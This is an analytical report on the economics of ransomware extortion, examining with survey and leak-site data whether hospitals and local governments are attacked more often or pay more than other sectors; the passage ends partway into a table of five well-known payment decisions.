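The most an organisation's managers would pay is V + wH, or whatever they can raise if that is less. Here V is the part of the organisation's own loss that paying would avoid, H is the harm to the public that paying would avoid, and w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that managers give to that harm. If paying avoids a third of each loss above, V is $0.5 million and H is $1.5 million. Managers who ignored the harm to the public would pay at most $0.5 million, and managers who counted it in full would pay up to $2 million. An extortionist who attacks a hospital is betting that w is well above zero and that the hospital can raise the money.

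### Does harm to the public make victims pay?

Managers who feel responsible for patients have a strong reason to pay quickly. Connecticut Public (2023) interviewed a negotiator whose client, a clinic, insisted that it could not go on because "people can't be without their health care". The criminals wanted $1.5 million, and the negotiator got them down to $435,000 over a weekend. The clinic paid and was running again by the end of Monday.

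Lawsuits can make an organization pay for harm to the public. Straw and colleagues mention a settlement in the first case that linked a cyberattack to a baby's death. A hospital that expects to compensate patients will count part of H as its own cost, even if its managers don't care about the patients. Elected officials also face blame for every day a service is down.

There are good reasons to expect the opposite, though, and one is timing. The main estimate of extra deaths is for patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. Negotiations can take days, so a payment may come too late for many of them. For patients who arrive later, staff can send ambulances elsewhere. H therefore falls over time, which gives the criminal a reason to press for a quick deal and the victim a reason to stall.

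A company that cannot operate may go bankrupt, so its owners might rationally pay almost as much as the company is worth. A city cannot go out of business in the same way, and it keeps collecting taxes. Its officials also have to justify spending public money on criminals, and some places ban such payments. A city can also get help from other governments. In July 2025, St. Paul, Minnesota, shut down its networks to contain an attack, and the shutdown stopped online payments. The state's governor sent the National Guard's cyber specialists to help, and the city refused to pay the ransom.

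The University Hospital of Guadeloupe took a similar position. On the evening of 21 November 2026, an attack encrypted the databases of the hospital, the largest on a French Caribbean island of about 380,000 people. *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that doctors postponed operations, suspended radiotherapy and cancelled a day's chemotherapy, while emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures continued. France's national cybersecurity agency said the incident appeared to involve ransomware. Two days after the attack, management said it had received no demand and would not pay one. The criminals therefore had no prospect of earning anything from the attack, even though patients had few alternatives on the island.

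In the same month, criminals claimed to have stolen medical records from Bordeaux University Hospital and threatened to publish them. The hospital reported no disruption to care, so the criminals' only leverage was the possible embarrassment of a leak.

Monadnock Community Hospital, a 25-bed hospital in Peterborough, New Hampshire, began diverting ambulances on 9 November 2026 and cancelled major elective surgery. It did not at first answer DysruptionHub's question about whether a cyberattack was the cause (*Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*, 2026), and later confirmed a "cyber incident" but not ransomware. *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that elective operations and laboratory tests were still on hold in early December. Nearby Cheshire Medical Center asked ambulance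 crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when it was safe, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026). If this was extortion, the outage lasted longer than the two or three weeks that hospitals usually took to recover their activity, and it also strained a hospital that had no part in any negotiation.

### Easy to enter, or likely to pay?

People often call hospitals and cities "vulnerable" because criminals can get in easily, which raises s, the chance that an attempt produces leverage. They also use the word when the victim cannot bear the interruption, which raises p, the chance of payment. The ASIS article calls healthcare particularly vulnerable because its data is valuable and staff need it to save lives. These reasons make payment more likely but don't make hospitals easier to break into.

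Its account of city governments draws on Tyler Moore, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Tulsa, and is mostly about why attackers can get in. Cities have tight budgets, buy slowly and cannot match private salaries for IT staff, so their systems tend to be old and they neglect basic precautions. McGlave and colleagues give similar reasons for hospitals, where many employees exchange email all day and the hospital may not update its old software often enough.

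Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In Guadeloupe, investigators are examining whether the attackers came through an IT supplier that criminals had reportedly compromised months earlier. An attack on a supplier can also stop care without anyone entering the hospital's network. The *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper by medical physicists, describes attacks on a radiotherapy company that affected more than 40 health systems. At one of them, Yale New Haven Health, more than 200 cancer patients could not be treated for more than a week. In Britain, the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory services for hospitals, reportedly led to 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death. When a supplier is attacked, it decides whether to pay, and it may give the patients less weight than their own hospital would.

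Breaking into a network does not always interrupt services. The University of Minnesota reports that 44% of the ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021 disrupted care. The other attacks may still have given criminals stolen data to bargain with.

Attacked hospitals tend to be larger than others, so old systems and small security teams are probably not all that matters. Neprash and colleagues found that attacked hospitals averaged 3,334 Medicare admissions a year, against 2,275 at unattacked hospitals in the same states. Only 7% of attacked hospitals were critical access hospitals, a category of small and mostly rural hospitals like Monadnock, against 28% of the others. Larger hospitals have more employees to fool and more money to pay with, though attacks on them may also be more likely to come to light.

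Some weaknesses raise both s and p. A hospital with two IT staff is less likely to notice an intruder and will take longer to restore its systems. The distinction still matters because the two terms affect criminals at different stages. The invented regional hospital in the earlier example returned $2,000 per attempt. Halving s through better entry defences turns that return into a loss of $1,500, and halving p through faster recovery turns it into a loss of $2,000. The two improvements have much the same effect on a criminal choosing whom to attack. But a criminal already inside the network can still expect to gain $140,000 from the hospital that only improved its entry defences, compared with $60,000 from the one that recovers faster.

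## Are hospitals and local governments attacked more often than others?

If extortionists chose the victims they had most leverage over, we should expect them to attack hospitals and cities more often than other organisations of similar size. Nobody has a complete list of attacks to check this against. Victims often keep quiet, criminals sometimes lie, and each count covers only the attacks its compiler can see. The counts therefore differ on which sector criminals attack most.

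### What each count measures

The security company BlackFog's *Q2 2026 Ransomware Trends Report* (2026) covers 306 attacks from April to June 2026 that became public, and another 2,027 that the company found only by watching leak sites. Healthcare had the most public attacks, with 81. Among the attacks found only on leak sites, it had 163, far behind services (509) and manufacturing (422). Government bodies accounted for 30 of the public attacks and 58 of the others.

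*Ransomware roundup* for 2025, by the technology research website Comparitech, lists 7,419 attacks, of which the victims confirmed 1,173. Manufacturers suffered 1,466 of the total, healthcare providers 444 and government bodies 374. The healthcare figure leaves out drug makers, billing firms and other healthcare companies that don't treat patients. Comparitech's *2025 ransomware roundup healthcare* found 191 attacks on those.

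The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts complaints mostly from American victims, records more than 3,600 about ransomware. Healthcare had the most, with 460, as the American Hospital Association (2026), the hospitals' trade body, pointed out. Matching the FBI's chart with the sector ranking reported by the news site CyberScoop gives 355 complaints from critical manufacturing, 258 from finance and 233 from government. More than 1,400 came from organisations outside the sectors that the US government classes as critical. About 5% of these were manufacturers of things like furniture, which would bring manufacturing to about 425.

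Coveware's figures cover only the victims who hire it. In the second quarter of 2026, 17.2% of its cases were in software services, 14.1% in healthcare, 13.1% in professional services (which include law firms), and 9.1% each in finance and materials. These percentages all match whole numbers of cases out of 99, so the sample was probably 99 cases, with 17 in software and 14 in healthcare. That three-case gap could easily reverse in the next quarter.

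| Count | Attacks | Healthcare | Government | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackFog, public attacks, Q2 2026 | 306 | 26% | 10% | 8% |
| BlackFog, leak sites only, Q2 2026 | 2,027 | 8% | 3% | 21% |
| Comparitech, both kinds, 2025 | 7,419 | 6% | 5% | 20% |
| FBI, complaints, 2025 | over 3,600 | 13% | 6% | 12% |
| Coveware, own cases, Q2 2026 | about 99 | 14% | not given | not given |

"Healthcare" is a broad category in all of these counts. Ransom-ISAC, a group that shares information about ransomware, uses a classification that includes fitness clubs and laser hair removal as well as hospitals and dialysis centres. A count of healthcare victims may therefore include few hospitals.

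American healthcare providers must also report large breaches of patient data to the US health department. The American Hospital Association (2025) counted 592 reports of hacking in 2024. Some of these hacks involved no extortion, and other industries have no equivalent federal list, so the reports cannot show whether criminals prefer healthcare.

Surveys ask organisations directly, which should catch the attacks that victims hide. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in State and Local Government 2024* (2024) found that ransomware had hit 34% of state and local government organisations in the past year, down from 69% the year before and the lowest rate of any sector. The true rate seems unlikely to have halved, since BlackFog's leak-site count for the second quarter rose by 17% between 2023 and 2024. Small samples may explain some of the drop. In 2026 Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders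 in 17 countries, an average of 127 per country before any division by sector.

### Who has to report, and who can hide

Comparitech's figures for 2025 show roughly how much disclosure distorts the public record. Victims confirmed 52% of the attacks on government bodies, 30% of those on healthcare providers and 12% of those on businesses. The ratio of government to business attacks is therefore about four times as high in a list of confirmed attacks as in a list that also includes criminals' claims. Governments may confirm more often because residents notice when they cannot pay a bill or get a permit.

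BlackFog attributes healthcare's lead among publicly disclosed attacks partly to the legal duty to report them. Rules for other businesses vary. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), 36 American states require organisations to report breaches to the attorney general or another agency, and only 21 make the reports public. Australia, which has strict disclosure rules, had 18% of the world's publicly disclosed attacks in BlackFog's count but was not among the top three countries on leak sites, where the third-ranked country had only 5%. Reporting rules probably explain most of that gap, though one group, "2019", had 12 disclosed victims, all Australian.

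Leak sites, by contrast, may understate attacks on hospitals. Groups use them to put pressure on victims who have not paid, and BlackFog found that victims got seven days on average before publication. An organisation that pays within that time may never appear. If hospitals pay faster than factories, the sites will list a smaller share of the hospitals attacked.

This bias would have to be very large for healthcare to be the most attacked sector. Suppose half of healthcare victims and a quarter of all others pay early enough to stay off leak sites. Healthcare's 163 listed victims would then represent 326 attacks, and its share would rise from 8% to about 12%. Manufacturing's 422 would represent 563. To match that, 71% of healthcare victims would have to pay before being listed.

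Leak sites also contain false or misleading entries. Some groups invent attacks, and others list organisations whose own networks they may never have entered. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a group called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data. The group later began adding MIP's clients to its leak site to get ransoms from them too.

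The FBI counts only victims who complain through its online portal, not those who contact a local field office instead. Manufacturing had the most ransomware complaints in 2024, with 258, so healthcare's total must have grown by at least 78% to reach 460 in 2025. Comparitech found that attacks on care providers rose only 2% over the same period. Either more healthcare victims complained or more of them settled before a ransomware group could list them, and the published figures don't show which.

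### Dividing by the number of organisations

A sector with more organisations will suffer more attacks even if criminals choose at random. The table below therefore shows 2025 complaints to the FBI per organisation and per worker in each sector, using rounded American totals from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many victims never complain, so the rates are only good enough for comparing sectors.

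| Sector | Complaints | Organisations | Per 10,000 organisations | Workers (millions) | Per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 460 | 550,000 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Manufacturing | 425 | 240,000 | 18 | 12.7 | 33 |
| Finance | 258 | 240,000 | 11 | 6.7 | 39 |
| Government | 233 | 91,000 | 26 | 20 | 12 |
| Law firms | 250 | 165,000 | 15 | 1.2 | 210 |

Healthcare has the lowest rate per organisation and the second-lowest per worker. The rate per organisation is low largely because most healthcare employers are small practices, such as dentists and family doctors. The rate per worker counts a large hospital as many small practices, which is fairer if attackers can get in through any employee. By that measure, criminals attack healthcare a little less often than manufacturing. If healthcare organisations are more likely than manufacturers to report attacks, the true gap is wider.

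Government has the highest rate per organisation and the lowest per worker. The 91,000 organisations are local governments. More than half are school districts and special districts for services such as water or fire protection, and many of the 91,000 have hardly any staff. The FBI's category also includes state and federal bodies, so the rate for local governments alone is lower. The average city is more exposed than the average business mostly because it is bigger.

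McGlave and colleagues identified 163 hospitals affected by attacks from 2016 to 2021. That is about 27 a year, or roughly 0.5% of the country's 5,000 or so general hospitals. This is about three times the rate of complaints from manufacturers in 2025, even though criminals attacked less in the earlier period. But an average hospital has around twenty times as many employees as an average manufacturer. Also, only 74 attacks affected those 163 hospitals, because hospitals in a chain often share computer systems.

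Size makes an even bigger difference among cities. The security company Barracuda studied 55 attacks on American state and local governments (Washington Times, 2019). About 45% of the municipalities involved had fewer than 50,000 residents, but around 95% of American municipalities are that small. About 17% of the victims had more than 300,000 residents, and fewer than 70 American cities are that large. These shares imply that criminals hit roughly one large city in ten and one small town in a thousand, although Barracuda's chief technology officer argued that smaller towns are often more vulnerable because they lack resources. The true gap is smaller, because attacks on big cities are more likely to reach the news and some of the victims were counties, but closing it would take an enormous number of unnoticed attacks on small towns.

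Surveys suggest much higher attack rates than counts of known attacks do. If a third of state and local governments were attacked in one year, the United States alone would have tens of thousands of attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Agencies Falling Victim to Ransomware Daily, Warns Study* reports that Comparitech found 187 attacks on governments worldwide in the first half of 2026, of which 31%, or about 58, were American. Many attacks stay hidden, but surveys also mostly describe larger governments, because a township with three employees has no IT director to answer one.

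In the third quarter of 2026, the latest with figures, Comparitech found 132 attacks on governments, up from 90 in the previous quarter and 91% more than a year earlier (Kobie, 2026, *No government entity, large or small, previously targeted or not, is immune*). The count covers every level from towns to national ministries. Comparitech's first report on the quarter put the increase over the previous quarter at 36% rather than the current 47%. Groups often claim attacks a month or more after they happen, so recent counts keep changing.

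Attacks on everyone else also rose. Coker reports 2,627 attacks in the quarter, 27% more than in the previous one, with increases of 72% in finance, 70% in technology and 39% in healthcare. Governments suffered about 5% of all attacks, the same share as in 2025. Comparitech's *Ransomware Roundup* for the first half of 2026 recorded 4,217 attacks, which puts governments' share at 4.4%. So there is little sign that criminals have shifted towards governments. Palmer's (2026) *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* reports a similar surge in separate data from the security firm NCC, which counted 1,073 victims in August and found industrial companies the most affected.

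### Selection or opportunism?

Some sectors will appear among the victims more often than others whether criminals choose a sector in advance or break in wherever they can and then pursue the most promising victims. Determining which they did requires evidence about how the attacks began.

The clearest case of attackers choosing their victims is the Silent Ransom Group's campaign against law firms. Coveware reports that in 2026 the group's members began walking into law offices, posing as IT staff, and persuading employees to let them use a computer. Attackers would not go to that trouble for a random victim. The very high rate of complaints from law firms is consistent with deliberate targeting, although other groups also contributed to that rate and lawyers may be unusually willing to file complaints.

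The leaked chats of Black Basta and Conti also show some selection by industry. The link Meurs and colleagues found between ransom demands and victims' revenue is weaker evidence of selection, because criminals can set a demand after breaking in.

John Riggi of the American Hospital Association says that ransomware gangs "specifically target health care hoping for a big payout". Comparitech's figures for 2025 give this claim little support. The average known demand was $615,000 for healthcare providers, $1.09 million for businesses and $1.55 million for governments, and gangs that singled out hospitals for big payouts would presumably demand more from them than from other victims. However, a few huge demands can change these averages a lot, and the healthcare average was $3.9 million in 2024.

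One expert quoted in TechNewsWorld similarly suggests that local governments attract criminals because an attack that affects more people may bring a bigger payout. But the same article reports that the median demand on governments was about $100,000 in the first half of 2026, so criminals appear to see most governments as victims with modest budgets. (Infosecurity Magazine reports this figure as the mean, which is unlikely because one demand in the period was for $3.1 million.)

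The evidence that gangs deliberately target healthcare is stronger for its suppliers. The IECC, Indiana's state cybersecurity council, argues that gangs spent 2025 copying the previous year's attack on Change Healthcare, which handles prescriptions and insurance payments across the United States. The American Hospital Association also expects criminals to pursue suppliers to disrupt many hospitals at once. Comparitech's counts fit this. Attacks on healthcare businesses that don't treat patients rose by 25% in 2025, while attacks on care providers barely changed. In the first quarter of 2026, according to Comparitech's *Q1 ransomware roundup*, attacks on these businesses rose another 35%, to 81, while attacks on care providers fell by 15%, to 120. Suppliers could also be easier to break into, so the trend is at most suggestive of deliberate targeting.

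Attacks that look like a campaign against one sector often come from a single weak point that many organisations share. In April 2026 a group called ShinyHunters stole data from Zara, 7-Eleven, Ralph Lauren and other well-known brands within a week. BlackFog traces these thefts to cloud services such as Salesforce and to an analytics tool connected to a data platform. The group also broke into Canvas, a teaching platform, and claimed to have records from nearly 9,000 schools and universities. In a count of victims by sector, that one breach would look like a sudden interest in education. In South Korea, known attacks rose from 10 in 2024 to 64 in 2025. Many of the new victims were asset management companies that shared one service provider, which Qilin had breached.

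Local governments can become victims in the same way. A group called WorldLeaks obtained 7.7 terabytes of Los Angeles police records, including officers' disciplinary files, from a file-sharing system that the City Attorney's Office used, without breaking into the police department's own network.

New groups often start with whatever they can reach. Settra, which appeared in June 2026, claimed 22 victims in seven countries within four days. Half of them had fewer than about 100 employees, but one was a South Korean conglomerate with 43,000. EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026) reports that attackers got in through internet-facing services in 28% of the third-quarter cases where the insurer Beazley's security arm could identify the entry route, twice the share in the previous quarter. Criminals can scan the whole internet for such services,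 regardless of who owns them.

Coveware also leans towards the view that attackers are opportunistic. It calls the number of employees a weak predictor of extortion risk, and says that stolen identities, remote access, sensitive data and the ability to recover matter more. In its cases for the second quarter of 2026, 75.8% of victims had between 11 and 10,000 employees, and the median victim had 750. But 19.2% had more than 10,000, and only a tiny fraction of 1% of companies are that large. Large companies must therefore be far more likely to appear in Coveware's caseload, partly because they are more likely to hire a specialist firm. Coveware's claim is more plausible if it means that size adds little to the risk once an attacker knows how exposed an organisation is. Coveware cannot test this because it has no data on the organisations that escaped attack.

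Overall, the evidence fits the NCSC's conclusion that most break-ins are opportunistic and that criminals mostly choose their targets afterwards. Law firms are an exception. Hospitals could be one for particular groups, such as Qilin, but the rates don't suggest that criminals as a whole seek them out.

### Rules that exempt hospitals

In March 2020, as Covid-19 patients began to fill hospitals, the ransomware groups Maze and DoppelPaymer told the news site BleepingComputer that they would spare medical organisations. Within days, Maze published data it had stolen from Hammersmith Medicines Research, a London company that tests new medicines, in an attack just before the promise. Ryuk, another large group, continued to attack hospitals, and in October 2020 American agencies warned of an imminent threat to them.

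When an attack broke a rule, the group sometimes gave the victim a free decryption key. In September 2020 criminals encrypted servers at University Hospital Düsseldorf and left a ransom note addressed to its parent university. After the police told them they had hit a hospital, they dropped the demand and supplied the key. The hospital still could not take emergency patients for almost two weeks. Conti gave Ireland's health service a free key within a week of the attack in May 2021, but kept threatening to publish patients' data. The service finished decrypting its servers in September.

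By 2022 LockBit's rules barred affiliates from encrypting the files of institutions where damage might cause deaths, such as maternity hospitals and heart centres, but let them steal data from any medical organisation. That December an affiliate attacked SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto. Almost two weeks later LockBit apologised and offered a free decryption key, but the hospital had already restored much of its system itself.

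ALPHV, also called BlackCat, is the best test of whether such rules work, because it publicly dropped one. It had claimed not to attack hospitals, but in early 2023 its affiliates attacked Lehigh Valley Health Network, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, and published photographs of cancer patients. In December 2023 the FBI announced that it had infiltrated ALPHV and could give hundreds of victims decryption keys. The group responded by telling affiliates that they could now attack hospitals and nuclear power plants, and that only the countries of the former Soviet bloc were still off limits. It also raised affiliates' share of each ransom to 90%.

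In February 2024, American agencies reported that healthcare had been the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims ALPHV had listed since mid-December. An ALPHV affiliate attacked Change Healthcare the same month. This is some evidence that the group's earlier ban on attacking hospitals had restrained affiliates. But ALPHV had also openly invited attacks on hospitals and offered affiliates more money, so lifting the ban may not be the only cause. The sample is also small, and leak sites omit victims who pay quickly.

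Even if ALPHV's rule reduced its own attacks, it may not have reduced the total, because an affiliate whose group forbids attacks on hospitals can take the same access to a group that allows them. Restraint may also not explain why attacks on healthcare providers rose only slightly in 2025 while attacks on businesses rose by 35%. Qilin, the most active group that year with 1,034 attacks, shows little reluctance to attack healthcare. Comparitech suggests that some groups may have turned to manufacturing and that healthcare providers may have become more alert.

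The timing of ALPHV's decision fits the idea that groups adopt these rules to avoid police attention. ALPHV had much less to gain from restraint once the FBI had broken into its systems.

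## Do hospitals and local governments pay more?

Criminals break into hospitals and cities about as often as expected for organisations of their size. They could still prefer these victims if hospitals and cities paid more often than factories do, or paid larger sums. Testing this requires knowing what victims in general pay, and sources disagree about that by a factor of two or more.

### What criminals collect

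Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, Chainalysis (2026), a company that traces these payments, added up the money that reached addresses it had linked to ransomware groups. The total was about $820 million in 2025, $892 million in 2024 and more than $1.2 billion in 2023, the record year.

The 8% fall in 2025 will probably disappear, because the company raises its totals as it links more addresses to criminals. Its 2024 total started at $813 million and has since risen. The company expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million. The fall from 2023 to 2024 was more than a quarter, too large for revisions of this size to remove.

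Claims on leak sites rose by 50% in 2025, so criminals' income per claimed victim fell by about a third even if the year's total reaches $900 million. Dividing $820 million by the 7,419 attacks Comparitech listed for that year gives about $110,000 per attack.

Coveware's cases give a longer history. Veeam, which owns Coveware, publishes its payment rates in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*. At the start of 2019, 85% of Coveware's clients paid, and the average payment was $12,762. In the last quarter of 2025, 20% paid, and the average was $591,988. Average income per case, which is the payment rate multiplied by the average payment, therefore rose elevenfold, from about $10,800 to $118,000, even though the payment rate fell by three quarters. The later figure depends on a few large payments and varies widely. It was about $294,000 in the second quarter of 2025.

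Payment rates fell to another record low in the second quarter of 2026, when only 15% of Coveware's clients in data-only cases paid. They rose slightly in the third quarter, which Coveware regards as normal variation, but nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment. The number of claimed victims kept growing. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted 2,830 on leak sites in the third quarter, the most in any quarter so far.

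### Why the payment rates disagree

The table shows, by year, three well-known series on how often victims pay. The Chainalysis rates come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Sophos dates its surveys by the year it asked the questions, so each survey mostly covers the previous year's attacks.

| Year | Coveware, clients who paid | Chainalysis | Sophos, victims with encrypted data who paid |
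|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77% | | |
| 2020 | 70% | | 26% |
| 2021 | 49% | | 32% |
| 2022 | 41% | 79% | 46% |
| 2023 | 37% | 72% | 46% |
| 2024 | 30% | 64% | 56% |
| 2025 | 24% | 29% | 49% |
| 2026 | | | 48% |

The series differ in both level and trend. Coveware's rate has fallen every year, while Sophos' rate has almost doubled since 2020.

Much of this arises because Sophos's 48% covers only the 1,214 organisations whose data the criminals managed to encrypt. Sophos surveyed 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, and most of the others stopped the attack before encryption. About 27% of all those attacked paid to get data back. The same calculation gives 35% for the 2023 survey, 39% for 2024 and 25% for 2025, so measured this way, the survey also shows a fall. More organisations now stop an attack early, and those whose data still gets encrypted probably include many of the worst prepared,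 so it isn't surprising that about half of them keep paying.

That does not settle the disagreement with Coveware, whose clients are mostly organisations already facing a demand. A common explanation for Coveware's lower payment rate is that it handles many data-only cases, in which the victim pays only for a promise not to release the stolen data. This fits the low rate in the second quarter of 2026 but not the last quarter of 2025, when Veeam puts the payment rate at 25% for data-only cases and 20% overall. Clients with encrypted systems must therefore have paid less than 20% of the time, under half the rate in Sophos' survey.

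The remaining gap is probably due to differences in who each sample includes. An organisation that hires Coveware gets a professional negotiator who is sceptical of paying, and one that quietly pays a modest ransom in the first two days never becomes a client. Sophos' respondents are IT managers at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, whereas about 42% of Coveware's clients in late 2025 had 100 employees or fewer. Another response firm, GuidePoint, reports a rate close to Coveware's. Six of its 29 clients (just under 21%) paid in the third quarter of 2026, compared with half of its 18 clients a year earlier, according to *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026). GuidePoint thinks its cases are unusually severe, which should push its rate up, so severity cannot explain why response firms report lower rates than surveys.

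Payment rates are high in other surveys too. The security company Proofpoint found that 54% of victims worldwide and 58% in Britain pay, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). None of these companies is neutral. Veeam sells backup software and benefits from the message that prepared organisations can refuse to pay, while Sophos and Proofpoint sell protection against the attacks they ask about.

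Chainalysis does not explain how it calculates its payment rate, but it ties the rate to the growth in leak-site claims, so it probably divides the payments it can trace by the number of victims that criminals list. Suppose a group attacks 100 organisations and 30 pay, 20 of them before the group lists them. The leak site shows 80 names, and 30 payments divided by 80 names is 37.5%, although only 30% paid. Enough victims pay before being listed for this to matter. Internal chats leaked from the Silent Ransom Group in 2026 identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents out of public view. Invented or recycled claims lower the rate. Pogorelec describes a group called DeadLock that published most of its third-quarter victims in one batch, apparently from older attacks.

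These errors may explain why the Chainalysis rate was nearly twice Coveware's in 2022 and close to it in 2025. They also overstate the fall from 64% to 29%. Claims rose by 50% in the same year, so the number of payments fell by only about a third. The average payment must therefore have risen by about a third if the 2025 total stays at $820 million, and by about half if it reaches $900 million.

The median payment that Chainalysis traced rose from $12,738 to $59,556. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes the rise to gangs concentrating on larger victims, while *Computing* attributes it to victims who hoped that a bigger payment would persuade criminals to delete their data. The first explanation seems to conflict with a remark in the Chainalysis report by Corsin Camichel, who founded the service that supplied the leak-site counts.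 He sees criminals moving towards small and medium-sized companies, on the assumption that they pay faster. It is also possible that the smallest victims stopped paying, which would raise the median without anyone paying more.

A payment rate for hospitals is useful only alongside a rate for other victims from the same source. A claim that "45% of hospitals pay" could suggest that hospitals pay more often than average when compared with Coveware's 24%, or slightly less often when compared with Sophos' 48%.

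### How often each sector pays

Sophos' survey is the best source for comparing sectors. In 2026, 72% of state and local governments with encrypted data paid the ransom, the highest rate of 14 sectors. Healthcare ranked eighth, at 45%. Media and entertainment companies were second, at 64%, and retailers were last, at 32%.

Sophos does not publish the number of victims behind each of these percentages. If the 1,214 victims were split evenly, each sector would have about 87. With 87 respondents, a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 35% to 55%. That range includes the rates for manufacturing (43%) and finance (50%) and the overall average. The survey therefore provides no evidence that hospitals pay more often than factories.

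The figure for local government looks much more reliable. It is 24 points above the average, a gap that chance would rarely produce even if Sophos had interviewed only 40 local governments. Sophos suggests that public bodies are under acute pressure to restore services quickly.

The previous year's survey casts doubt on this. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025* (2025) gives some figures for other sectors, including 190 state and local governments. Criminals encrypted data at 59% of these governments, or about 112, but only 26 told Sophos how much they had paid. Some may have paid without disclosing the amount, but in the survey as a whole, the number of organisations that gave an amount (836) almost exactly matched the number that said they had paid. If state and local governments were equally open, about 23% of those with encrypted data paid, less than half the average for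 all sectors.

The payment rate probably rose from 23% to 72% because the survey company reached different sorts of local governments in the two years. It is hard to believe that local governments became three times as willing to pay within a year, and chance can't explain both figures, since 23% is as far below the average as 72% is above it. A margin of error assumes a random sample, and a panel of IT managers who agree to answer questions about ransomware is not one. If the 2026 sample contained about 87 local governments, pooling the two years gives a payment rate of about 45%, slightly below the average.

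For healthcare there are five years of figures:

| Survey year | Healthcare victims with encrypted data | Share who paid | Share who paid, all sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 61% | 46% |
| 2023 | 101 | 41% | 46% |
| 2024 | 201 | 53% | 56% |
| 2025 | 99 | 36% | 49% |
| 2026 | not given | 45% | 48% |

In 2022 healthcare providers paid ransoms much more often than other victims, and the sample was large enough that the difference is unlikely to be chance. In all four surveys since then, they have paid less often than average, though three of the gaps are small enough to be noise. People who believe that hospitals are especially likely to pay may be relying on outdated evidence from 2022.

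A criminal choosing whom to attack would care about the share of attacks that lead to payment, and by that measure healthcare was an even worse target. In the 2025 survey, 53% of the attacked healthcare providers stopped the attack before encryption. Only 36 of the 292 providers, or 12%, paid to recover data, compared with about 25% of victims in all sectors. This leaves out payments from providers who were extorted only over stolen data. Such extortion affected 12% of the providers, the highest share of any sector, so the true gap is probably smaller.

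A separate Ponemon Institute survey, which Proofpoint paid for, also found that a smaller share of victims are paying. It questioned 705 IT staff at healthcare organisations in May 2026. Of the organisations that ransomware had hit, 31% said they paid, down from 51% in 2022, and the share fell every year in between (Hinton, 2026, *Healthcare Ransom Payments Keep Falling. Downtime Still Drives The Bill*). The survey covered only healthcare organisations, so it cannot show whether they pay more often than others. Response firms and Sophos give several reasons why fewer victims pay, including better backups, and these apply to hospitals as much as to other organisations.

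### How much each sector pays

In the 2025 survey, the median payment was $150,000 for healthcare providers, the lowest of any sector, and $2.5 million for state and local governments, the highest. The median across all sectors was $1 million.

The healthcare figure is based on 36 payments, but the typical payment was likely small. Eleven of the 36 were below $100,000 and 25 were below $500,000, so the true median is probably between those two amounts. The median may not stay that low, since it was $1.47 million a year earlier, based on 99 payments.

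The median also understates what criminals earn from the sector, because an affiliate who attacks many hospitals would receive the average payment, not the median. One of the 36 providers paid $5 million or more, which alone adds at least $139,000 to the average. Ponemon's respondents reported an average of $1.09 million for the largest ransom they had paid, which is consistent with a few large payments among many small ones.

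Sophos warns that the government figure, from 26 payments, is "indicative only". It is also about 25 times the median demand on governments that Comparitech found in the first half of 2026, which was about $100,000, and victims do not usually pay far more than criminals ask. Comparitech's list covers bodies of any size, including small towns, whereas Sophos surveyed only organizations with at least 100 employees. A criminal who gets into a typical town government should therefore expect a payment much closer to $100,000.

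An organisation's size may explain more of the difference in ransom payments than its sector does. In Sophos' 2026 survey, the median payment was $50,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those with revenue above $5 billion. The range between sectors in 2025 was much narrower, from $150,000 to $2.5 million. An average American general hospital has revenue of about $228 million, which puts it in a revenue group whose median payment was $305,000.

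Other evidence suggests that size matters less. Veeam says that ransoms in Coveware's cases follow the severity of the incident more closely than the size of the company, and Meurs and colleagues found only a weak effect of revenue in Dutch data. The Dutch result does not necessarily conflict with Sophos's, because the Dutch study held factors such as insurance and data theft constant, while Sophos only grouped victims by revenue. Large companies may pay more partly because they have more insurance and more data to steal.

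American victims also pay more often than others. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026) found that 56% of American organisations with encrypted data paid to get it back. The median American payment was $1 million, against $769,000 worldwide. Much of what people believe about hospitals comes from American cases, so some of it may be true of American victims in general, not just hospitals.

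The sector figures give little support to the idea that hospitals pay the most. Chainalysis calls healthcare providers "lucrative targets", but its example is the attack on DaVita, a kidney dialysis company, which exposed the records of almost 2.7 million patients. A large theft of records does great harm to patients, but it earns the criminals money only if someone pays, and the report gives no payment figure for DaVita or for healthcare as a whole.

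### Five well-known decisions

Famous cases have probably shaped opinion on this subject more than surveys have, and they are easy to misread. In 2023 criminals attacked two large casino companies within days of each other. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million. Executives still cite this as proof that paying is cheaper, but Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, tells them the cases are "kind of apples to avocados" because the criminals stole different data and encrypted different systems.

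The same caution applies to these five:

| Victim | Ransom | Decision | Known cost besides the ransom |
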